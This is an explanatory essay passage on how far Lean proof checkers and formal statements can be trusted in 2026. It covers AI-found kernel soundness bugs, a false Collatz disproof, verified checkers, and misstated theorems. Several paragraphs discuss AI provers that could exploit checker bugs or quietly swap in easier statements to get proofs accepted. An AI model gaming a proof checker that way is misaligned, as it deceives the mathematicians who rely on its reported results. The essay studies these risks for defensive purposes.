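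The software around the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company traced this to a bug in a function that cuts up text, and stressed that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

### The first searches with AI

Until 2026 Lean's record was very good. Nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few such bugs in the following years, until AI models became good at looking for them.

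Carneiro had already explained in *Lean4Lean* (2024) why nobody should rely heavily on such a record. Soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never imagined that anything could go wrong and so wrote no tests. They can survive years of ordinary use and still be easy to find for someone who looks in the right place.

In March 2026 Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several checkers for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean. Stérin cautioned that the searches had received unequal help from experts, so a system with more faults may simply have had better-informed people directing the search.

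Claude's search in March found no faults in Lean's official kernel, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes one that the developers repaired in August. The fault was already present in version 4.28.0, five numbered releases earlier, so it may well have been there when Claude searched. A search that finds nothing does not show that the kernel has no faults, because another searcher, or the same one with more help, might find some.

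On 22 July Lean's developers fixed the first of the summer's faults, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool the manual recommends for proofs from untrusted sources.

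### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is almost a century old, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that contained a disproof. The files had no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the result.

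The disproof relied on a fault in Lean's kernel, so it gave no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the fault to how the kernel handles certain data types. Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a family tree might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Such a definition is *nested* because the new type appears inside another type, here the type of lists.

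The kernel handles a nested definition by rewriting it in a simpler form. Some types have a parameter that plays no part in building their members, and the rewriting dropped whatever the user had supplied for that parameter before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could therefore supply a meaningless expression and develop it into a proof of False.

Someone writing Lean in the ordinary way could not have triggered the fault, because the part of Lean that processes users' text does check these parameters and would have reported an error. Exploiting the fault required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

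Nanoda's acceptance is more surprising, because Chris Bailey wrote it independently, in a different programming language, and it included the check that was missing from the official kernel. But the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated fault. It did not verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. The disproof got past both checkers because the position that the official kernel never examined held an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and the current version already contained a fix. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted that part of its code from the kernel.

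On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a short proof of False and reported the problem. The developers published a fix one hour later and released the patched version the same day. The fault had gone unreported for three days after the repository appeared. A sensational claim probably attracted scrutiny faster than a false lemma in a dull part of a library would have.

The proof needed two separate faults and appeared within about a week of the report of one of them, which is odd. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the fault in Lean had only just become available. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps if users keep both checkers up to date, since the attack needed two different bugs. This is reasonable for accidental errors but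 less reassuring for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows of a fault in each checker can design a proof that uses both.

### The August faults

Openwall quotes de Moura as saying of the affair, "This is going to keep happening." More faults appeared within days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Only two of the five could affect people who used comparator, and running an independent checker such as nanoda would have protected them.

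The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further repairs that the developers released on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find one of the faults. The kernel tests equality conservatively, so it sometimes fails to identify two equal expressions as equal. It stored its positive results and combined them, so the result of one comparison could depend on which comparisons it had made before. An OpenAI agent used this fault to produce two different false proofs. The developers replaced the combined record with a simple list of results, and made the kernel verify the reasoning principles it generates for data types, which it had previously accepted without checking.

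The faults had very different consequences for someone who also ran nanoda.

| Fault in Lean | Release with the fix | Would nanoda have stopped the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in a nested data type (Collatz) | 28 July | Yes, but only in a version with its own unrelated bug fixed |
| Failure to recognise some expressions that may describe propositions | 10 August | Yes |
| Memory of earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes |
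| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | 21 August | No, it accepted the false proof too |
| Memory corruption while the kernel runs | 21 August | Yes |

### What the faults mean for honest proofs

These discoveries show how many faults a determined search can find, but an honest proof must run into one far less often. The Collatz fault required a program that bypassed Lean's normal checks. The memory corruption required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and more than two billion references to a single object, enough to overflow the counter that tracks them. The fault in the stored comparisons required a carefully arranged coincidence between numbers the kernel uses internally.

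A person or model with an honest but mistaken argument would have to meet such conditions by chance, at the very step where the argument was wrong, and in a way that made the step pass. A long proof has more places where this could happen than a short one, but it would still be a remarkable coincidence.

If honest proofs had depended on these faults, the repairs should have broken theorems that the kernel used to accept. The best place to look for such theorems is Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines and many contributors. The release notes on the repairs mention no library theorem that had to be withdrawn. In late November, the repaired official kernel accepted all of Lean Kernel Arena's Mathlib test, as did nanoda, lean4lean and two newer checkers with correctness proofs of their own. This evidence is indirect, because the library changes constantly and a contributor could have quietly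 repaired a proof. But it fits the view that the faults hardly affected mathematicians, even though they mattered to attackers.

It is less clear where AI-written proofs belong. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted might exploit a bug if that is easier than proving the theorem, even if nobody told it to deceive. Breitner calls this concern theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked, although he has seen publicity stunts designed to look that way. But this is one well-placed observer's experience with the models of 2026, and those models are also very good at finding such bugs. The manual's policy of treating unreviewed AI proofs as malicious therefore makes sense, even though most are probably honest.

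### Several checkers

*Lean4Lean* names three ways to catch or prevent mistakes in a proof checker: testing it, writing another one independently, and proving it correct. Lean relied mainly on independently written checkers until 2026, and the Collatz affair damaged the reputation of that approach.

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Checkers like nanoda need *proof objects*, which are complete records of each formal proof. Paulson compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare does not work either.

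Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s and that Isabelle uses. In this design, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, and those functions correspond to the rules of inference. The system does not need to keep a proof object. Paulson argues that systems with proof objects also tend to put too much into the kernel, including the machinery for data types that failed in the Collatz affair. He mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, his own system, too.

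The August faults partly answer Paulson's first criticism. Nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that the OpenAI agent had built from the stored comparisons, so it would have protected anyone who ran it, although an AI model discovered the fault. A second checker also needs a proof object to check. But Paulson's criticism of large kernels looks stronger after August. Breitner has since written a tool that builds Lean's data types out of five basic ones and proves that the expected reasoning principles hold for them. This is close to the approach Paulson recommends, and the tool also caught both of the OpenAI agent's proofs.

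How much a second checker adds depends on how different it is from the first. The 36 entries in the arena are not all independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an entry from an earlier round that is a modified copy of nanoda. Even checkers with separate code can share an error, as the table above shows for the test of whether something is a proposition. Agreement between checkers therefore raises the probability that a proof is valid by less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

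Running several checkers has become easy for projects of ordinary size. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, since version 4.35.0, a single Lean command rechecks a project with five kernels. He says this does not work for the very largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. They will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed. The largest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, are therefore also the hardest to check repeatedly.

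### Public tests

The arena, which started in January 2026, tests each new checker on the mistakes of earlier ones. When someone finds a soundness bug, the maintainers can add a file containing a false proof that every checker should reject. One such file tests for the fault in the stored comparisons. In an earlier round, two other checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accepted this file, as the old official kernel had. By late November none of the 36 entries accepted it, though a few declined it or ran out of time.

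The tests were useful from the beginning. Breitner (2026) opened a discussion in *Lean Kernel Arena*, and on its first day a user asked about an invalid file that nanoda had accepted.

But a test suite mostly contains mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and people writing new checkers can study it in advance. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* warns that the arena counts any failure by nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would look like a correct answer. The arena also has 30 files on which either verdict is acceptable, and the checkers disagree on many of them. The maintainers do not know of any way that these cases could lead to a false theorem, but until July nobody had reported a way that an unused parameter in a nested data type could lead to one.

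The tests can also show that a claim about a checker is exaggerated. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls that checker "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", since it declines anything it does not support, but in the November results the checker accepted two invalid proofs.

### Checkers with correctness proofs

A proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction would also rule out mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. Carneiro had been working for years towards such a proof for lean4lean. When the Collatz fault appeared, his proof did not yet cover the relevant data types, and lean4lean's code contained the same bug. De Moura says that anyone trying to complete the proof would have found it.

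Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he began directing Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple version of set theory. The checker could contain mistakes and still be trustworthy, because each run would produce its own justification. It could process a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, so he abandoned it. He then turned to a checker called con-leche, for which a single proof covers every run.

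Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a *model* in set theory, meaning an interpretation that makes its statements true. In Carneiro's interpretation, each Lean type stands for a set, and an object of that type is a member of the set. `False` stands for the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, which has none, so con-leche cannot accept one if the correctness proof's assumptions hold.

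The correctness proof does not slow the checker. According to de Moura, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel. In November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) listed con-leche among the checkers that had accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

However, con-leche's proof, like the proof about sorting, does not cover the compiled program that the computer runs. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the supporting code that runs alongside the program, could still produce a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's and Rust's compilers or supporting code share a bug, so such a bug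 is unlikely to make both checkers accept an invalid proof.

The correctness proof also needs maintenance. Lean's developers are simplifying the logic that the kernel implements, and Breitner has to adjust con-leche and its proof to match each change. Breitner wrote in December that AI had reportedly completed lean4lean's missing theory, but nobody had published the result.

### Who checks the proof of the checker

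Bugs in Lean's official kernel made con-leche necessary, yet the same kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This looks circular, because people who have to trust the old checker to believe in the new one seem to have gained nothing.

People who use con-leche need to trust the official kernel for much less. Before con-leche, a bug in that kernel could affect any submitted proof, including one that an attacker had designed to exploit the bug. For con-leche's users, such a bug matters only if it affected con-leche's correctness proof, which is a single public proof that anyone can examine and other programs can check. The arena uses con-leche's own Lean files as a test, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept them. Con-leche accepts them too, but this adds little, since a broken checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness.

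Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, a limit that better engineering cannot remove. If Lean could prove without assumptions that a checker for its whole logic never accepts a contradiction, it would be proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Con-leche's correctness proof avoids this by assuming that the set theory behind its model is consistent.

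Bresolin and Mamino discuss doing the proof outside Lean, in a version of Isabelle designed for set theory. This would give Lean a kernel that people could trust without already trusting Lean, but the proof would still rest on assumptions about sets. A theorem that a person proves from the axioms of set theory and a referee approves also rests on such assumptions. Gödel's limit is therefore no reason to trust machine-checked proofs less than other proofs. An unconditional proof of consistency would not be worth much anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

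Ken Thompson described a more practical difficulty in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers normally use an older version of a compiler to compile the next one. Thompson's example was a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the code for doing this whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and every later compiled version will still contain it. Similarly, someone could read every line of a proof checker's source code, find nothing wrong, and still run a program that accepts a false theorem.

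Using several compilers would make this attack much harder. To make con-leche and con-ron accept the same false theorem, an attacker would have to corrupt both Lean's compiler and Rust's. The arena also includes con-agua, a checker written in assembly language, which is so close to machine code that it needs no ordinary compiler. David A. Wheeler showed that people can test a compiler for Thompson's trick by rebuilding it from its source code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

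Another answer is to prove the machine code correct, so that nobody needs to trust the compiler that produced it. CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, and its developers have built proof checkers for other logics in this way. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what users still have to trust. They have to trust that the definitions of the input format and the logic are right, that the description of the processor and its surroundings is accurate, and that HOL4, the proof assistant the developers used for the verification, is sound. HOL4 has a small kernel of the kind that Paulson recommends.

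## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

Even a perfect kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Running more checkers does not help, because they all check the proof against the same statement. A person reading the proof might notice the mistake, but that chance is lost if nobody reads it.

### How a valid proof can establish the wrong theorem

Some misstatements come from the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose someone wants to state that a function f on the natural numbers is bounded, which means that a single number c is at least as large as all of its values:

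```
theorem bounded (f : Nat → Nat) : ∀ n, ∃ c, f n ≤ c :=
  fun n => ⟨f n, Nat.le_refl (f n)⟩
```

Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that a function f is bounded above, and writes `∀ n, ∃ c, f n ≤ c`. Lean accepts a proof of this for every function, including f(n) = n, which has no upper bound. The statement allows a different c for each n, so c = f(n) always works. The correct statement is `∃ c, ∀ n, f n ≤ c`, which is false for f(n) = n.

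A theorem is also worthless if nothing satisfies its premises. Here the author meant the numbers between 5 and 10 but typed the limits in the wrong order:

```
theorem always_seven (n : Nat) (h : 10 < n ∧ n < 5) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

`omega` is Lean's automatic procedure for simple arithmetic. It succeeds here because no number is both above 10 and below 5, so the assumptions contradict each other. In a research-level theorem, two technical conditions may contradict each other even though each looks sensible.

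Conventions can change the meaning of a statement too. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the libraries supply arbitrary "junk values" where ordinary mathematics has none. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all set 1/0 to 0:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

Some proof assistants define the reciprocal of 0 as 0, although no number has the reciprocal 0 in ordinary arithmetic. This convention does no harm in a statement that excludes division by zero, but an author who forgets to exclude it may have stated something other than what they meant.

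An author can also redefine a familiar word. If a file defines "prime" to mean "odd", Lean will correctly accept a proof that 9 is prime. A statement may also cover fewer objects than its name suggests, as when a theorem about "groups" applies only to finite ones. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, list these among six kinds of mismatch. Another is the deliberate substitute, where the author formalises a more convenient claim and relies on an informal argument that it implies the original.

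### The constant in the Kepler conjecture

Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, used such a substitute. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, take balls of radius 1 and represent a packing V by the centres of its balls. In slightly simplified notation, their statement is:

```
∀ V, packing V → ∃ c, ∀ r ≥ 1,  |V ∩ B(0,r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r²
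```

The left side of the inequality is the number of centres inside a spherical container of radius r. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The first term, about 0.74, is the density of the grocers' pyramid. The second shrinks towards zero as the container grows.

Because "for every packing" comes first, c may depend on the packing. The formal theorem still implies the Kepler conjecture, since the density of an infinite packing is a limit, and c/r tends to zero for each packing however large its c may be. Scharf (2017) agrees in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*. Hales and colleagues had disclosed the choice two years before Scharf's paper, writing that they "only formalize the weaker statement that allows c to depend on V". Kallel and El Louadi are therefore too harsh when they call this the clearest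 documented case of a misplaced quantifier and write that the intended statement needs one constant for all packings.

The weakness does limit the theorem's other uses. If a packing has only N balls, c = N always works, because no container can hold more than N of them. This makes the formal statement trivial for finite packings, just as `bounded` is trivial for every function. Scharf wanted bounds for finite packings, so she went back through Hales's argument and calculated a single constant that works for all packings. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, gives its value as 24,373 and describes the calculation as informal. Anyone who needs a bound for a finite number of balls is relying on that calculation as well as on the formal proof.

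Hales worries more about a translation between two proof assistants, which he calls the weakest link in the project. His colleagues proved one part of the argument, a classification of certain graphs, in Isabelle, while the rest of the project used HOL Light. Someone translated the classification theorem by hand, and the HOL Light proof takes the translated version as an assumption. If the translation contains a mistake, both proofs could be valid without together proving the full result. But both versions of the theorem are formal, so software can do most of the comparison, and two of Hales's colleagues have begun to build a translation that depends less on hand copying.

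### The value of zeta at 1

An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on a junk value that nobody had chosen. David Loeffler had defined the zeta function in Lean and announced a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that this statement amounted to the claim that if s is not a negative even integer and ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

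The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean's version must have one. Kevin Buzzard and J. Ellenberg pointed out that if this value were 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1. The formal hypothesis would then be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

Loeffler had built the function in stages, and one stage subtracts the term 1/(1 − s), which Lean evaluates as 0 at s = 1. After what they call a lengthy and delicate computation, Loeffler and Stoll found that Lean's ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. They then proved in Lean that the value is not zero, so the original statement had, by luck, meant the right thing.

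Like Klowden and Tao with Fermat's Last Theorem, Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system might exploit such a corner case, which here would have produced a false disproof. A slip can just as easily produce a false proof, as in the earlier `always_seven` example.

### Ten results and 218 definitions

The Riemann hypothesis uses one specialised notion, which the community's library defines. Many research results use several. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof, and put the formal statements in separate files so that people could check the statements without reading the proofs.

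Kallel and El Louadi measured the release from a copy they archived on 28 August. The proofs took up 21,581,745 bytes and the statements 56,901, or 379 bytes of proof for each byte of statement. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the material.

The rest is harder to read than its size suggests. The statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 local definitions, and a reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term. Two results needed only three definitions each, but the result on spherical codes (arrangements of points on a sphere) needed 60. A result on how hard it is to find the closest point in a lattice needed 40, including OpenAI's own definitions of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If that definition of NP were wrong, the theorem would mean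 something else.

More local definitions mean more to check, but not necessarily more errors. Authors often have to write their own definitions because libraries lack many specialist notions, and Kallel and El Louadi admit that their count gives an easy definition the same weight as a hard one. It is more worrying that OpenAI's own records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed it. A person may also have read the statements, but the description names no specialist who did.

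### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public dispute over what Lean had proved. Mathematicians can build from any group an algebra called its *group von Neumann algebra*, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. For example, the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group under addition with a carry, like hours on a four-hour clock, and another when each bit is added separately. The groups differ because four copies of 01 are needed to get back to 00 with the carry, but only two without it. Both groups still give the same algebra, four copies of the complex numbers.

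In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group's algebra determines the group if the group has two properties. The first, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form gxg⁻¹). The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which means, roughly, that whenever the group acts by rotations on a space and almost fixes some vector, it fixes some non-zero vector exactly.

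OpenAI's model found an infinite family of counterexamples that work like the pairs of bits. Zhou (2026) explains the basic pair in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. Each group combines the same group H with a different commutative group D. Adding any element of the first D to itself gives zero, but the second D has elements of order four, which means that it takes four copies to reach zero. No element of H except the identity returns to the identity when repeatedly combined with itself, so any element of order four must come from D. Only the second combined group has such elements, so the two groups are different. Their algebras agree because they keep only part of the information about D and lose the difference between adding with a carry and adding without one.

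A day later J. L. Nielsen published a critique that called the counterexample invalid. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, summarises the critique. Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). In Nielsen's view, the lemmas about ICC concerned a transformed version of that group and missed some of the elements that mattered. Nielsen had not independently checked whether the other group was ICC and conceded that the code might well prove it. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled.

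This objection fails as it stands. Kallel and El Louadi read the formal statement and report that it includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. If OpenAI's model had proved the condition for one group and then used it for another, the kernel would have rejected the step. A critic would have to show that a definition in the statement is wrong or that the proof exploits a soundness bug. The release used Lean 4.32.0, which predates the July repairs, but Nielsen's complaint was about what Lean had proved, not about the kernel. Nielsen's own Lean files do not settle the matter either. If they used the same groups and definitions as OpenAI's, Lean would have accepted a contradiction. Nielsen more probably formalised a different group.

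Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics and treat the dispute as a special kind of mismatch, which an auditor cannot resolve by reading the statement alone. But the theorem asserts that groups with certain properties exist, so a reader who has checked the definitions of those properties does not need to know which groups the proof uses.

There are other reasons to give the critique little weight. Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it and that other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. They add that the institution it named appeared to exist only as a website, and that the critique appeared to be machine-generated. The mistaken objection to the Riemann archive also came from a J. L. Nielsen. On 13 September the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of the critique's seventeenth version, which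 still ended, "The conjecture remains open."

Kallel and El Louadi raise a better question, which is whether OpenAI's definition of property (T) tests the group on too few spaces. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to prevent paradoxes like the one Girard found in Martin-Löf's first type theory. OpenAI's definition tests the group only on spaces in the group's own universe, while the usual definition has no such limit. The restriction is harmless here. If a countable group failed the test on a larger space, it would also fail on a part of that space spanned by countably many vectors, and the lowest universe contains a copy of every space of that size.

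The conjecture is false in any case, because Zhou disproved it separately with a different construction, which keeps both H and D fixed and changes only how one acts on the other. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the argument, which Zhou then checked and rewrote. Zhou thanks several specialists for comments, including Yehuda Shalom, who proved the theorem on property (T) that the paper uses.

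According to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), Zhou's paper confirms that the conjecture is false but constructs only two groups, and as of 10 September nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result about an infinite family. The Sienickis' review project had collected one assessment of that result, which was favourable. The online encyclopedia MathWorld now presents the infinite family as established, which shows that people have accepted it but not that anyone has checked it. Confidence in the infinite family therefore still depends on OpenAI's Lean proof and the 22 local definitions in its statement.

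Reviewers can also misread a statement. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit of another of the ten results. The audit reported that a lemma used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The typeset paper marked failure with a bar over the symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The auditor withdrew the criticism because the error was in the extracted text, not in OpenAI's paper.

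### How often statements are wrong

Famous disputes are poor evidence of how common such mistakes are, because people hear about a statement mainly when someone objects to it. The largest count comes second-hand from 梦晨, who mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements that developers use to test AI provers. The auditors reported 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples, empty theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed machine verification. This count does not give an error rate, because one statement may account for several findings and the share of faulty statements depends on how many the auditors examined.

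Errors in a benchmark's formal statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The prover loses points when a statement is false and so cannot be proved, and it gets credit for solving a hard problem when an error has made the problem trivial.

The ten OpenAI results are a small sample of research-level statements. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. This is encouraging, but some assessments were not thorough, and most focused on the mathematics rather than the Lean statements. Ten results are also too few to rule out a substantial error rate. If one in ten such statements were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about a third of the time.

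There is even less evidence on how often AI provers succeed through a loophole. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a short post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) warns that a language model may replace a problem with an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent, but gives no figures. Kallel and El Louadi say the obvious next study would be to apply their list of mismatches systematically to a large collection of statements.

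Rare slips in statements could still account for many apparent solutions, just as flawed proofs could make up much of a collection like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts even if mistakes are rare, and Lean would not catch the slips. Suppose a slip made 2% of a collection's statements easy, and a prover solved all of these but only 5% of the rest. About 29% of its successes would then be spurious. A surprising solution to a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

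### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

People can also be wrong about which text a formal proof supports. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to prove that solutions can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI also published a 166-page paper with a proof in ordinary mathematical language.

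Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept this for the theorem but not for the paper's written proof. In the process they describe, an AI system starts with a faithful formal statement of the theorem and, using the written proof as a guide, revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it. The system does not have to follow the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

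In one school-level example, ChatGPT was given a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have concluded that the wrong factorisation was right.

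Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier-Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean files uses m + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean files prove a different inequality by a different method, and its bound includes a quantity that the paper's version does not.

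Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they are not judging its correctness. The paper's argument for the first lemma looks sound in outline. Solving the equation loses one power of the frequency and taking m derivatives loses m more, while m + 4 derivatives of the input gain m + 4. The resulting terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, which does no harm when the input is smooth.

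These differences do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but they do matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work, because Lean has not checked that lemma. Hales and colleagues had made the same distinction for the Kepler conjecture. They formalised a new version of the proof, corrected hundreds of small errors, and wrote that they could not claim to have verified the original.

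A company's announcement may be broader than either the theorem or the paper. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes theorem concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people use "the Navier-Stokes problem" to mean the version without such a force. They also wrote in September that a review, which included checking whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, was still unfinished. In December OpenAI released six papers on spaces that share the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the accepted theorem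 does not cover.

### Making a statement easier to trust

The most effective precaution is to use definitions that other people already rely on. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis used the statement in Mathlib, which, as Fukui notes, people had written years before, so they could not have shaped it to suit the proof. In OpenAI's August release, by contrast, the model that found the arguments also formalised them afterwards. When no library has the right definition, whoever wants the result can settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof, and software can later confirm that nobody changed it.

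Authors can also prove *sanity lemmas*, simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. For a theorem with complicated premises, the most useful lemma shows that some example satisfies them all. Looking for such an example would have exposed the problem with `always_seven` at once. For a claim like `bounded`, one can take a case where the claim should fail, such as f(n) = n, and check whether it can still be proved in Lean.

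The best sanity lemmas determine the defined object uniquely. Only one function is complex differentiable everywhere except at s = 1 and agrees with the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. A proof that Lean's zeta function has these two properties therefore shows that it is the right function, however Loeffler constructed it, everywhere except at s = 1, which is where the early statement was in doubt.

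Another precaution is to state the same claim in two ways and prove the versions equivalent. An undetected mistake would then have to affect both versions in the same way. In 2020 Gomes and Kontorovich wrote a different formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, based on a related series. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove that version equivalent to their own, but had not attempted it.

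All of these methods compare one formal object with another. Kallel and El Louadi, who take the idea from the philosopher James Fetzer, argue that at some point a person has to judge whether a formal sentence means what mathematicians have in mind. To prove that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone must first write the question in formal terms, and then they have to ask whether this new version matches the informal question.

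The argument shows that no formal proof can make the last comparison, but an AI system might still make it informally, as a person does, by reading the definitions and thinking about them. AI systems are already useful for this. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which lemma worried them, it reported the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But that result covers every possible text, including the worst ones, and gives no reason to think that people would do better.

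The better reason for involving people is that they decide what the question is. What Connes meant by his conjecture depends on how he and other mathematicians use its terms, so they have the final say on whether a formal version captures it. An AI system can predict their answer, perhaps very accurately, but a reader who accepts the prediction has to trust the system. The reader has little basis for that trust if the same company's models also wrote the statement and the proof.

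Fukui argues that choosing the formal statement has become the real review, and Kallel and El Louadi want journals to make checking it a job for a named person, who reads the statement and vouches for it. The job is small but needs expertise. OpenAI's statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a suitable specialist could read it in an afternoon, but would need days to be sure that its definitions express what Connes conjectured.

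## Checking a proof that nobody has read

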